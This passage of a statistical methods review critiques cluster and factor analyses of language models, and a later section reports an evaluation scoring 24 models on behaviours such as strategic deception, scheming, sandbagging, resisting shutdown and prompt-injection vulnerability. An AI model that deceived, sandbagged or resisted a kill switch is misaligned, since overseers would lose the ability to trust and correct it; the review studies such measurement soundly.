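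BIC penalises each extra class heavily when there are few models and many items. On a battery of 100 items, an extra class adds 101 parameters, so with 30 models the log-likelihood ℓ has to rise by about 172 to offset the penalty. BIC also relies on a large-sample approximation, and 30 models are not a large sample.

Studies of language models often choose k partly for reasons other than cluster quality. Chetlapalli and colleagues found the highest silhouette, 0.33, with two groups, but used three, which scored 0.24. They wanted one representative of each group to vote on forecasting questions, and two voters often tie. The three representatives also forecast better than the two, scoring 0.302 against 0.262 on one of their benchmarks. These are good reasons to use three groups for forecasting, and they say explicitly that they do not regard the groups as intrinsic types.

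*Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories* (2025) clusters 42 AI evaluations of stories. Four groups had a silhouette of 0.420 and five had 0.418, and the study chose five partly because they were easier to interpret. It also says that 0.418 confirms a statistically significant structure, but a silhouette cannot establish significance without a null distribution for comparison. The evenly spaced scores above reach a silhouette of 0.48.

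Silhouette scores based on different distances are not comparable. *Artificial Finance* (2025) clusters language models together with 48 countries by their answers to 14 survey questions about money. The silhouette score was 0.92 with correlation distance and about 0.55 with three other versions of hierarchical clustering, although all four grouped the language models similarly.

### Three studies of language models

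Haase, Mendling and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing*, grouped models by the quality of their office work, such as emails and meeting minutes. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* grouped them by the marks they gave to 6,081 answers from programming students. Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *REGARD*, grouped them by the emotional tone of their Russian-language answers about 500 people, places, events and other subjects from the post-Soviet region.

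| Study | Models | Features | Method | Groups | Choice of k | Stability checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | 11 | Average scores on 10 quality criteria | K-means | 3 (of 1, 6 and 4 models) | Set by the researchers | None reported |
| *A systematic comparison* | 18 | Counts of the marks 0, 0.5 and 1; rank correlations between models' marks | K-means on the counts; tree from the correlations | 6 (of 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2) | Highest silhouette, about 0.5 | Comparison of the two methods |
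| Chetvergov and colleagues | 19 | Three tone scores and the rate of generic answers | Ward linkage | 3 (of 8, 7 and 4) | By eye, from the tree | A second judge and two other prompts |

None of the three tested whether the groups would survive a change in the set of models, which resampling could have shown.

The groups that Haase and colleagues found look like sections of a ranking. GPT-4o is alone in the top group, the "premium all-rounder", with a usefulness score of 9.50 out of 10. The middle group runs from 8.60 to 8.90 and the bottom group from 8.05 to 8.50. GPT-4o scores 0.60 above the next model, but only 0.10 separates Gemma 3, the lowest in the middle group, from Llama 3.3, the highest in the bottom group. That is smaller than the gap of 0.20 between two members of the bottom group.

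Scrucca and colleagues report a rule of thumb that each class should contain more than 5–8% of the sample. That rule cannot exclude a group of one here, because one of 11 models is about 9% of the sample. GPT-4o also supplied all the scores in the main analysis. Two other models had judged the same work, but the three judges agreed poorly, so Haase and colleagues kept only GPT-4o's scores. They found that GPT-4o did not rate its own work disproportionately highly compared with the other two judges.

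In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, k-means uses mark counts, which ignore which answers received which mark, while the tree uses correlations, which largely ignore how strict a model is overall. The published counts cast doubt on the study's report that both methods gave consistent groups. The outlier group contains GPT-4.1 nano, which gave 4,186 zeros, and Claude Haiku 3.5, which gave 1,281. In Euclidean distance between counts, Claude Haiku 3.5 is about 1,810 from the centre of that pair and about 1,220 from the centre of the group of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Step 2 of k-means would therefore have moved it out of the outlier group.

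Some of the study's descriptions also conflict with its counts. It describes the GPT-5 group as giving mostly 1s and very few 0s, but GPT-5 gave 2,893 zeros and 1,843 ones. It describes both DeepSeek models as frequent users of 0.5, but deepseek-reasoner gave that mark to only 13% of answers, compared with 45% for deepseek-chat. The six groups mostly follow developer and product line, which fits the high correlations between related models. However, the study's descriptions of each group's marking style are unreliable.

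Chetvergov and colleagues grouped models using four features. A judge model scored each answer for valence (how positive it is), arousal (how emotionally intense it is) and dominance (how powerful its subject appears). The fourth feature is the share of answers that the judge flagged as generic. They named the groups "evasive", "moderate" and "expressive".

The generic-answer rate probably had the most influence on the grouping. It ranges from 0.2% to 55%, while average arousal ranges only from 0.34 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cut at a height of about 0.30 suggests that the features were not standardised, in which case the feature with the widest range has the most influence. For example, Qwen2.5-14B was placed in the moderate group even though its arousal of 0.35 is slightly below the evasive group's average of 0.36. It gave generic answers 22% of the time, while every evasive model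 did so at least 30% of the time.

The checks in *REGARD* support the measurements more than the groups. The two judges' arousal scores correlated at only 0.46 on individual answers, but their rankings of the 19 models by average arousal correlated at 0.93. The difference in arousal between the groups narrowed when the prompt asked for a neutral description, and narrowed further when the prompt asked for the model's attitude in different words. The last result counts against a claim about behavioural types, since the original and reworded prompts both invite an opinion.

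### Testing groups on the data that formed them

After clustering, many studies test whether the groups differ. Haase and colleagues ran an F-test on each of their ten criteria. F is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them, adjusted for the numbers of groups and models. For usefulness, F was 28.01 (p < 0.001), and the groups accounted for 88% of the variance.

The p-value would be valid if the groups had been chosen without using the scores. But k-means chooses groups with little variation within them, which makes F large. When k-means splits the 11 evenly spaced scores from the earlier example into three groups, F is 32.7 and the p-value is about 0.0001. This result is stronger than the one from the real data, even though the evenly spaced scores contain no groups. The comparison is not exact, because Haase and colleagues clustered on all ten criteria together, not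 on usefulness alone.

They acknowledge that the tests are only descriptive because the clustering algorithm optimises the separation between groups. Yet they call the results strong evidence that the clusters capture meaningful differences. The caveat undercuts that conclusion, since the algorithm would produce large differences whether or not the clusters were meaningful.

Their results for political bias are a clear example. A test on the scores for individual tasks found no difference between the 11 models (p = 1.000). After clustering, the groups differed significantly (p < 0.05), although the models' averages all lay between 9.75 and 9.85 out of 10. The result changed because averaging over tasks removed the variation between tasks from the comparison, and because the test compared groups formed partly from the same scores.

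*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes this practice as "double dipping". Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) measured its effect in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* by simulating 2,000 data sets, each a cloud of 100 points with no groups. They split each cloud into three clusters and compared two of them with a standard test, which produced far too many small p-values.

Splitting the sample does not remove the false positives. Gao and colleagues clustered half of the points, assigned each remaining point to the cluster it most resembled, and ran the test only on those remaining points. The false positives remained because the points were assigned using the same values that the test then compared.

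A standard p-value measures how often a difference this large would arise between two fixed groups with the same true average. Their test measures how often it would arise among only those data sets in which the clustering method would have produced the same two groups. Chen and Witten (2022) extended the approach to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to one feature at a time, which is what a study with separate criteria needs. The original version assumes that observations are independent, which is unlikely to hold for models from the same family.

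*REGARD* has a milder form of the same problem. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that the groups differ in their rate of generic answers partly because that rate was one of the four features used to form them. When they removed every generic answer, the evasive group's arousal was still 0.14 below the expressive group's, so generic answers do not explain the whole difference between the groups. But arousal was also one of the four features, so the gap in arousal is partly a result of how the groups were formed too.

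### How far the count depends on the method

The number of clusters found in the same data can vary considerably, as a dispute about creative writing shows. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Both papers cluster responses, not models, so neither count measures how many types of model exist.

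The original claim relied on a two-dimensional plot of the responses' embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 15 models on 12 topics, or 750 responses per topic, and found that plots of this kind captured only 25–41% of the variance. They then clustered the embeddings themselves with three methods:

- A mixture model, which like latent class analysis assumes a hidden class for each response, chose 22–41 clusters per topic when BIC set the number.
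- HDBSCAN found 6–17.
- Spectral analysis, which links each response to its most similar neighbours and looks for nearly separate parts of the resulting network, suggested 4–23.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue only that all three methods point to more than two clusters, and do not defend any of these counts. They also report that the counts change easily. Raising HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 responses to 50 cut the median count across topics from 32.5 to 4, and left some topics with only two clusters.

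The number of clusters also depends on the size of the sample. Jiang and colleagues shared 2,150 responses from 43 models, which the mixture model divided into 42 clusters. With random subsets of 15 models and 750 responses, it produced only 16–18 clusters, and HDBSCAN's count fell from 5 to 2 or 3. A study that tests more models, or collects more responses from each, may therefore report more clusters even if the models behave no differently.

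Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the responses without embeddings. They had Claude Fable 5 list what each of their own 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some responses offering several metaphors. Of the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, the supposed second cluster.

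## Factor analysis: describing models by a few dimensions

Factor analysis places every model on a few scales, called factors, rather than in a group as clustering does. Researchers infer the factors from columns of the table whose values tend to rise and fall together across models. A column may hold results on one item, a whole benchmark or one kind of behaviour. Studies of language models often find a single large factor that is positively related to nearly every column. They differ on whether there are also smaller factors, and nobody has settled what the large one measures.

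### The factor equation

Factor analysis usually starts by standardising the columns, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two factors, it assumes that the score of model i on column j is:

zᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + eᵢⱼ

The model's positions on the two factors, fᵢ₁ and fᵢ₂, are its factor scores. The loadings, λⱼ₁ and λⱼ₂, show how strongly the column depends on each factor. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, is specific to that column. It includes random noise and the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an unusual answer format (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). The method assumes that the remainders of different columns are unrelated, so the factors must account for every correlation between columns.

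Researchers observe only the scores, so they work out the loadings from the correlations. With a single factor, the correlation between two columns is the product of their loadings. Suppose a logic test correlates at 0.72 with a chemistry test and at 0.45 with a photo test, and the chemistry and photo tests correlate at 0.40. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.9 for logic, 0.8 for chemistry and 0.5 for photos. Squaring a loading gives the share of that column's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81% for logic, 64% for chemistry and 25% for photos.

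With several uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two columns is the sum of such products, one for each factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write this for all the columns at once:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Here R is the table of correlations between columns, Λ is the table of loadings, and Ψ holds the variance of each column's remainder.

### How principal component analysis differs

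Several of the studies below use principal component analysis (PCA) but call the components factors. PCA finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most between models. It then finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Kearns shows that this amounts to the factor equation without the remainder, so noise and quirks specific to one column end up in the components.

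The first principal component tends to account for more of the variance than a single factor would, especially when there are few columns. If every pair of p columns has correlation r, a single factor accounts for a share r of the variance, while the first component accounts for r + (1 − r)/p. With r = 0.5, the component's share is 62.5% for four columns and 51% for 37.

Maimon and colleagues applied both factor analysis and PCA to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, and the results often differed after the largest dimension. They prefer factor analysis, partly because models' average factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, compared with 0.28 for PCA. This is weak evidence for factor analysis, since only 13 models had ratings and a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than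 either method, at about 0.86.

### Choosing the number of factors

A factor analysis has four steps:

1. Extract the factors by estimating their loadings. Principal axis factoring, a common method, starts with a guess at how much of each column's variance the factors explain. It finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle.
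2. Decide how many factors to keep.
3. Rotate the factors, which replaces the loadings with an equivalent set that is easier to interpret.
4. Name each factor after the columns with the highest loadings.

The usual rules for the second step rely on eigenvalues. A dimension's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of a table with p columns add up to p and average 1. Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variance than a single column. But because the average is always 1, the largest eigenvalues exceed 1 even in random data. Maimon and colleagues combined this rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and kept eight factors.

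Parallel analysis sets a stricter standard:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Generate many random tables with the same N and p, or shuffle each column of the real table separately.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random table. These form the null distribution.
4. Starting with the largest, keep each factor whose eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the matching random ones, and stop at the first that does not.

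*GENSTRAT* (2026) applies the method to the strength of 12 models in 50 strategic games. The first factor accounted for 38% of the variance, slightly above the 95th percentile of 33% in simulated data with no common factor. With only 12 models, a factor that explains almost a third of the variance could be noise.

Testing a second factor against pure noise can be misleading, because a large first factor leaves less variance for the second than it would have in random data. *GENSTRAT* therefore compares the second factor with those from simulated data that contain exactly one factor. The second factor accounted for 16% of the variance, and 19% of the simulated tables had a second factor at least that large, so the analysis gives no good reason to keep it.

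The number of factors also depends on which columns the table includes. *CogBattery* (2026) gave cognitive tests to 54 models. Parallel analysis kept two dimensions for the main set of scores but only one for the 12 key scores alone.

### Why rotation changes the story

The same data can support different sets of loadings. Suppose an analysis of four tests finds two uncorrelated factors. This invented table shows one set of loadings in the middle columns and another in the two columns on the right.

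| Test | General ability | Text rather than images | Text ability | Image ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Logic puzzle | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Chart | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Photo | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The loadings in the middle describe models that differ in overall ability and also lean towards text or images, while those on the right describe models with two separate abilities and no general one. Both sets imply the same correlations. The equation and the logic puzzle correlate at 0.74, which is 0.70² + 0.50² with the middle loadings and 0.85² + 0.14² with those on the right. The equation and the chart correlate at 0.24, which is 0.70² − 0.50² with the middle loadings and 2 × 0.85 × 0.14 with those on the right.

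The loadings on the right come from turning the two axes by 45 degrees, like redrawing the grid on a map without moving the towns. The models' factor scores change to match. A model that is one unit above average in general ability and leans one unit towards text becomes 1.41 units above average in text ability and exactly average in image ability. Its predicted score on every test stays the same, so the two descriptions fit the data equally well by any measure.

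Researchers therefore choose a rotation by convention. Varimax makes each loading either large or close to zero, as far as possible, while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Oblimin does something similar but allows the factors to correlate. Either would give loadings like those on the right, where each test belongs mainly to one factor. Without rotation, the loadings would be more like those in the middle, because the first factor accounts for as much variance as possible. So whether a study reports one general ability or several separate ones can depend partly on whether the factors were rotated.

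Rotation also complicates comparisons between studies, because two analyses can find the same dimensions but place the axes differently, which makes their loadings look unrelated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds five factors. It then repeats the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time, and rotates each new result to match the original before comparing the two.

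Naming the factors adds another layer of interpretation. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. One of their eight factors is called "Social / Ethical Judgment". Its highest loading is 0.38, for a task about toxic comments, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance even in that task. The next highest loading, 0.33, is for a general knowledge test.

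### From three abilities to one

Kearns credits Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) with the first factor analysis of language models' abilities, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. A method that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors. After an oblimin rotation, they named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the three abilities were distinct but related.

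The three-factor solution did not fit the data well. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. RMSEA, an index of error, was 0.26, when it should be 0.10 or less. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few models and ran a second, Bayesian analysis, which also produced three factors and grouped most tasks the same way.

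The name "reasoning" is also questionable. The tasks with the highest loadings on that factor include mathematics problems, but also TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. A task from the LSAT, a law school admission test that requires a lot of reasoning, had a loading of only 0.46. Burnell and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA and BBQ require models to reason about a question instead of relying on stored knowledge. Alternatively, the factor may partly reflect training to follow instructions. Models trained this way scored higher on it (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50).

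A year later, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73.

Ilić and Gignac began with a confirmatory analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tests belong to which factor. Their theory, from research on human intelligence, had four abilities under a general one. The analysis failed because some of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but one-factor and two-factor solutions both fitted poorly.

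The version they accepted has a general factor, which accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. It also lets the remainders of three pairs of tests correlate, which relaxes a basic assumption of the factor equation. They arrived at this version after seeing what failed, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The choice of tests also favoured a large general factor. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some items on which better models did no better than weaker ones. They acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor, so they avoid calling it "artificial general intelligence". Differences in the models tested may also help explain why they found one dominant factor and Burnell and colleagues found three.

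*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found a simpler result. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The study used principal axis factoring, so noise specific to one benchmark did not inflate that share as it would in PCA.

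Models may have more than one ability even when a single factor dominates their scores across ten benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their score on one test, which uses abstract picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. The 0.09 estimate is very imprecise because there were so few models, but it suggests that a battery with more tests of this kind might have produced a second factor.

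### Claudiness

Epoch AI's analysis of its benchmark data found a possible second dimension, the Claudiness described earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) credits the analysis to Burnham, who used PCA without rotation. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and had positive weights of 0.19 to 0.30 on all the main benchmarks. The second component had its largest positive weights on four agentic benchmarks and its largest negative weights on two vision benchmarks and a set of very hard mathematics problems.

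The name came from a colleague of Burnham's, who looked at the pattern and said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all Claude releases, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The direction of a component is arbitrary, so the dimension could equally have been named after OpenAI's models.

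Claudiness is a contrast partly because PCA components have to be at right angles to each other. When the first has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones. A high score therefore means that a model is weaker at vision and mathematics than its general capability would predict, though it may still beat most other models at both.

The dimension may not be real. It was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis, and many of the scores were estimates. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap from the scores of the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closest. This can strengthen a pattern that already exists. If three Claude models do well on an agentic benchmark and a fourth has no score on it, the fourth's estimate will probably be based on the other three, and doing well on that benchmark will look even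 more typical of Claude. A fair parallel analysis would put the same gaps in the random data and fill them in the same way.

Burnham uses the two components to discuss why benchmark scores rise together. In what he calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce a large first component. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

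Krakauer draws a similar distinction between a general factor as a statistical summary and a general factor as a cause. The summary exists whenever tests correlate positively. A general factor could cause those correlations, but so could overlapping training data or the tendency of newer models to do better at everything. Krakauer also finds that, on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. This comparison is only suggestive because it involves eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one.

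Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. Larger models do better on almost every test, which is enough to make all the tests correlate. In *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

### A general factor of alignment

The studies above concern capabilities, but *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) similarly analyses tendencies. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattering the user, protecting private data and resisting attempts to bypass safety rules. In many scenarios, the simulated user's follow-up messages depend on how the model responds. In one, an entrepreneur wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the entrepreneur compares the business with Uber,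 and later mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored every response from 1 (exactly the bad behaviour under test) to 5 (exemplary). The models' overall averages ranged from 2.92 (Mistral Large 3) to 4.66 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet). Petrova and Burden dropped 27 scenarios on which every model had the same score, averaged each model's remaining scores for each behaviour, and applied PCA to the resulting table of 24 models and 37 behaviours.

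The behaviours mostly rose and fell together. Of the correlations between them, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. In the parallel analysis, only the first component exceeded its random threshold, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 against 5.34. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified construct, like general intelligence in people.

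The loadings on the first component vary a good deal between and within the six categories of behaviour. A high score always means good conduct, so a high score on "deception" means the model refuses to deceive.

| Category | Behaviours | Average loading | Highest loading | Lowest loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | 8 | 0.91 | Strategic deception, 0.96 | Commercial optimisation, 0.80 |
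| Scheming | 8 | 0.79 | Long-horizon sabotage, 0.93 | Self-preferential bias, 0.50 |
| Safety | 5 | 0.77 | Privacy, 0.93 | Tool use safety, 0.58 |
| Honesty | 8 | 0.69 | Deception, 0.96 | Sandbagging, 0.23 |
| Robustness | 3 | 0.57 | General robustness, 0.80 | Instruction hierarchy, 0.43 |
| Corrigibility | 5 | 0.55 | Goal stability, 0.89 | Self-preservation, −0.11 |

Some low loadings may only reflect easy scenarios. Nearly all the models did well on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test), with an average score of 4.83. When models barely differ on a behaviour, noise makes up more of the variation, so the behaviour cannot correlate strongly with anything else.

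Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading. Petrova and Burden give a model a 5 for supporting a kill switch and a 1 for arguing against it, so a negative loading would mean that models with better conduct overall are slightly less willing to accept being shut down. They interpret it the opposite way, to mean that better aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour.

Neither interpretation has much support, because the loading of −0.113 is close to zero and corresponds to about 1% of the variance. With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour was −0.26. Answers about shutdown therefore seem to have little to do with the other behaviours, and there is no good evidence of a conflict between them.

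Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours, but argue that several indicators agree. One is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items measures the same thing, which was 0.978 out of 1. However, alpha depends only on the number of items and how strongly they correlate:

alpha = pr/(1 + (p − 1)r)

With p = 37 and an average correlation r of 0.54, the formula gives 0.977. The first component's share also follows largely from the average correlation. If every pair of behaviours had a correlation of 0.54, the share would be 55%. Neither the 0.977 nor the first component's share is therefore independent evidence that the behaviours correlate.

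The parallel analysis also doesn't rule out a second dimension. The second component has an eigenvalue of about 2.9, below the threshold of 5.34, but that threshold assumes that all 37 units of variance are noise, and the first component already accounts for 22.3 of them. If the remaining 14.7 units were noise spread evenly over the behaviours, the largest eigenvalue among them would rarely exceed about 2.1 (5.34 × 14.7/37). Uneven noise would raise this limit somewhat. A test that includes one factor in the simulated data, like the one in *GENSTRAT*, might therefore find a second dimension of alignment.

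### What the alignment factor could be

General capability explains part of the alignment factor. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that score correlated with the factor at 0.72. The two therefore share 52% of their variance, and Petrova and Burden stress that nearly half remains unexplained. But with only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so capability could account for anything from 16% to 78% of the variance. Some of the unexplained variance must also be noise.

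Developers' training practices could explain much of the rest. A company that invests heavily in safety training usually trains against flattery, deception, privacy violations and manipulation at the same time. Its models then score well in all four areas, even if each behaviour needed separate training. The ranking fits this explanation, with Claude models in first, second and fourth place and Mistral's three models at the bottom. Models that only their developers can run averaged 4.05, against 3.41 for models that anyone can download. Petrova and Burden name similar training as a possible cause in their list of limitations.

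The consequences depend on which explanation is right. Petrova and Burden suggest that if behaviours cohere, training a model to be honest might also make it less manipulative, and a few tests could stand in for many. If the behaviours correlate only because companies train them together, neither would follow. A new developer that trained only for honesty would get an honest model that might still manipulate people, and a short test of honesty would not reveal this.

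Correlations between finished models cannot settle whether behaviours are linked within a model or only through developers' choices, but experiments that change one behaviour at a time can help. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) uses prompts, examples and further training to push copies of three models towards or away from particular traits, producing 73 to 89 successful variants of each model. The 19 traits tended to move together along three factors, which were similar in all three models. Some behaviours therefore do seem to be linked within a model, because pushing one trait would leave the others unchanged if developers' choices were the only link. The links form several groups rather than one general factor. The 19 traits differ from Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours, so the results are not directly comparable.

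Using a single AI judge could also make behaviours look more alike than they are. If Claude Opus 4.5 prefers a certain tone or level of caution, models that write that way will get higher scores on every behaviour. Judges can differ considerably. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts, and the first component across the seven accounted for only 60% of the variation in their scores on average.

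The halo effect, a better-known problem, is less of a concern here. It occurs when a judge's overall impression of a piece of work affects the marks for its separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) finds it in AI judges of essays, though generally no more than in the human raters of the same essays. But Petrova and Burden use separate scenarios for each behaviour, so an impression from one conversation cannot affect the scores for two behaviours. To produce a halo effect across behaviours, the judge would have to react to something common to all of a model's responses.

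Petrova and Burden compared the scores of the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with those of human raters and two other AI models. On 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of five human raters. On about 450 conversations, they correlated at 0.77 with the scores of GPT-5.2 and at 0.72 with those of Gemini 3 Pro. All three AI judges rated Claude models higher than the others, by 0.34 to 0.39 points, so Claude Opus 4.5 does not seem to favour its own family. However, the judge and the human raters rarely agreed on which faults a response contained, with agreement of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

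These checks make it unlikely that the judge created the whole factor, because people and rival models rank responses in much the same order as the judge does. They do not show how much the judge inflated the correlations. Researchers could measure this by having one judge score half of the behaviours and another score the rest. If behaviours scored by different judges correlated as strongly as those scored by the same judge, a single judge's preferences could not explain the correlations.

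Similar training remains the more serious alternative explanation, since none of Petrova and Burden's data can exclude it. Their results are good evidence that current models that behave well in one way tend to behave well in others, but they give little evidence about why.

### Cutting factor scores into types

Factor analysis produces positions on scales, and researchers who want types have to divide those scales. They start by estimating each model's factor scores. For a single factor, the method that Maimon and colleagues use reduces to:

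f = Σ(λⱼzⱼ/uⱼ) / (1 + Σλⱼ²/uⱼ)

Here uⱼ = 1 − λⱼ² is the variance of column j's remainder, and the sums run over all the columns. Columns with high loadings, and therefore small remainders, count the most. The resulting estimate has a standard error of 1/√(1 + Σλⱼ²/uⱼ). With four columns that each have a loading of 0.8, the standard error is 0.35.

The simplest way to make types is to cut the scale at a chosen point, such as the average, and label the two sides "high" and "low". The labels hide how uncertain some placements are. With a standard error of 0.35, a model whose estimated score is 0.2 above the cut has about a 28% chance of having a true score below it.

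Splitting each of two factors at its average gives four types, but which models share a type depends on the rotation. In the invented table of four tests, suppose model P scores 0.9 for general ability and 0.2 for its lean towards text, while model Q scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both are above average on both factors, so both are "strong models that lean towards text". After the rotation, P scores 0.78 for text ability and 0.49 for image ability, so it is "good at both". Q scores 0.85 and −0.42, so it is "good at text, poor at images". The rotation puts the two models in different types without changing the distance between them.

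Clustering the factor scores with k-means avoids this problem, because k-means depends only on the distances between scores, and a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated does not change those distances. Clustering them still requires a check for gaps.

Petrova and Burden base their "failure mode archetypes" on scores for individual behaviours instead of factor scores. They look for behaviours on which a model scores below 3.5, and describe 17 of the 24 models as privacy-vulnerable, 14 as manipulation-susceptible, 10 as scheming-risk and 10 as injection-vulnerable. The 24 models share 51 labels, so many have more than one. The labels are useful as lists of weaknesses, but they do not sort models into separate types. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored only 3.36 on one kind of injection attack, which puts it below the same threshold as much weaker models.

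A cut treats models on the same side as alike and models on opposite sides as different. That is reasonable if few models lie near the cut, or if the cut marks a standard that matters in practice, such as the lowest score at which a company would release a model. Otherwise, the types can misrepresent how similar the models are. With Petrova and Burden's overall scores, a cut at 3.5 would put Llama 4 Maverick (3.51) in a different type from Qwen3 Next 80B (3.45) but in the same type as Claude 4.5 Sonnet (4.66).

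## Telling separate types from a continuous spread

Calling groups of models "types" implies that the models differ in kind and not only in degree. Psychologists have argued for decades about which is true of people, and most of the tests for telling the two apart come from that dispute.

### Tidy groups from an even spread

In the earlier example, k-means divided 11 evenly spaced scores into three groups that accounted for 89% of the variance. Any even spread gives a similar result, because dividing it into k equal sections accounts for 1 − 1/k² of the variance, which is 75% for two groups, 89% for three and 94% for four.

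The share of variance that a split accounts for can fail to distinguish two real types from an even spread cut in half. For example, if two equally common types have bell-shaped scores with centres 3.5 standard deviations apart, the scores have two distinct peaks. Splitting them down the middle accounts for about 78% of the variance, which is close to the share for an even spread cut in half.

### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

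Correlations between items do not help either, because classes and factors can produce exactly the same ones. Suppose every model belongs to one of two classes and, as latent class analysis assumes, results on different items are unrelated within a class. Let cᵢ be 1 if model i is in class 1 and 0 if it is in class 2. The model's score on item j is:

xᵢⱼ = mⱼ + dⱼcᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here mⱼ is the average score of class 2, dⱼ is the difference between the averages of the two classes, and eᵢⱼ is the model's deviation from the average of its own class. These deviations are unrelated across items, so two items can vary together only through cᵢ. If a share π of the models is in class 1, the variance of cᵢ is π(1 − π). The covariance of two items, which is their correlation before dividing by their standard deviations, is therefore:

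covariance of items j and k = π(1 − π)dⱼdₖ

Let λⱼ = dⱼ√(π(1 − π)). The covariance is then λⱼλₖ, the same product of two loadings that the factor equation gives for a single factor. Here the factor is class membership, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It takes only two values, but we can't tell that from the covariances.

For example, suppose half of the models pass each item 90% of the time and the other half pass it 20% of the time. Then dⱼ is 0.7 and the covariance is 0.25 × 0.7² = 0.1225. Each item has a variance of 0.2475, so every pair of items correlates at 0.49. One continuous factor with a loading of 0.70 on every item would produce the same correlations.

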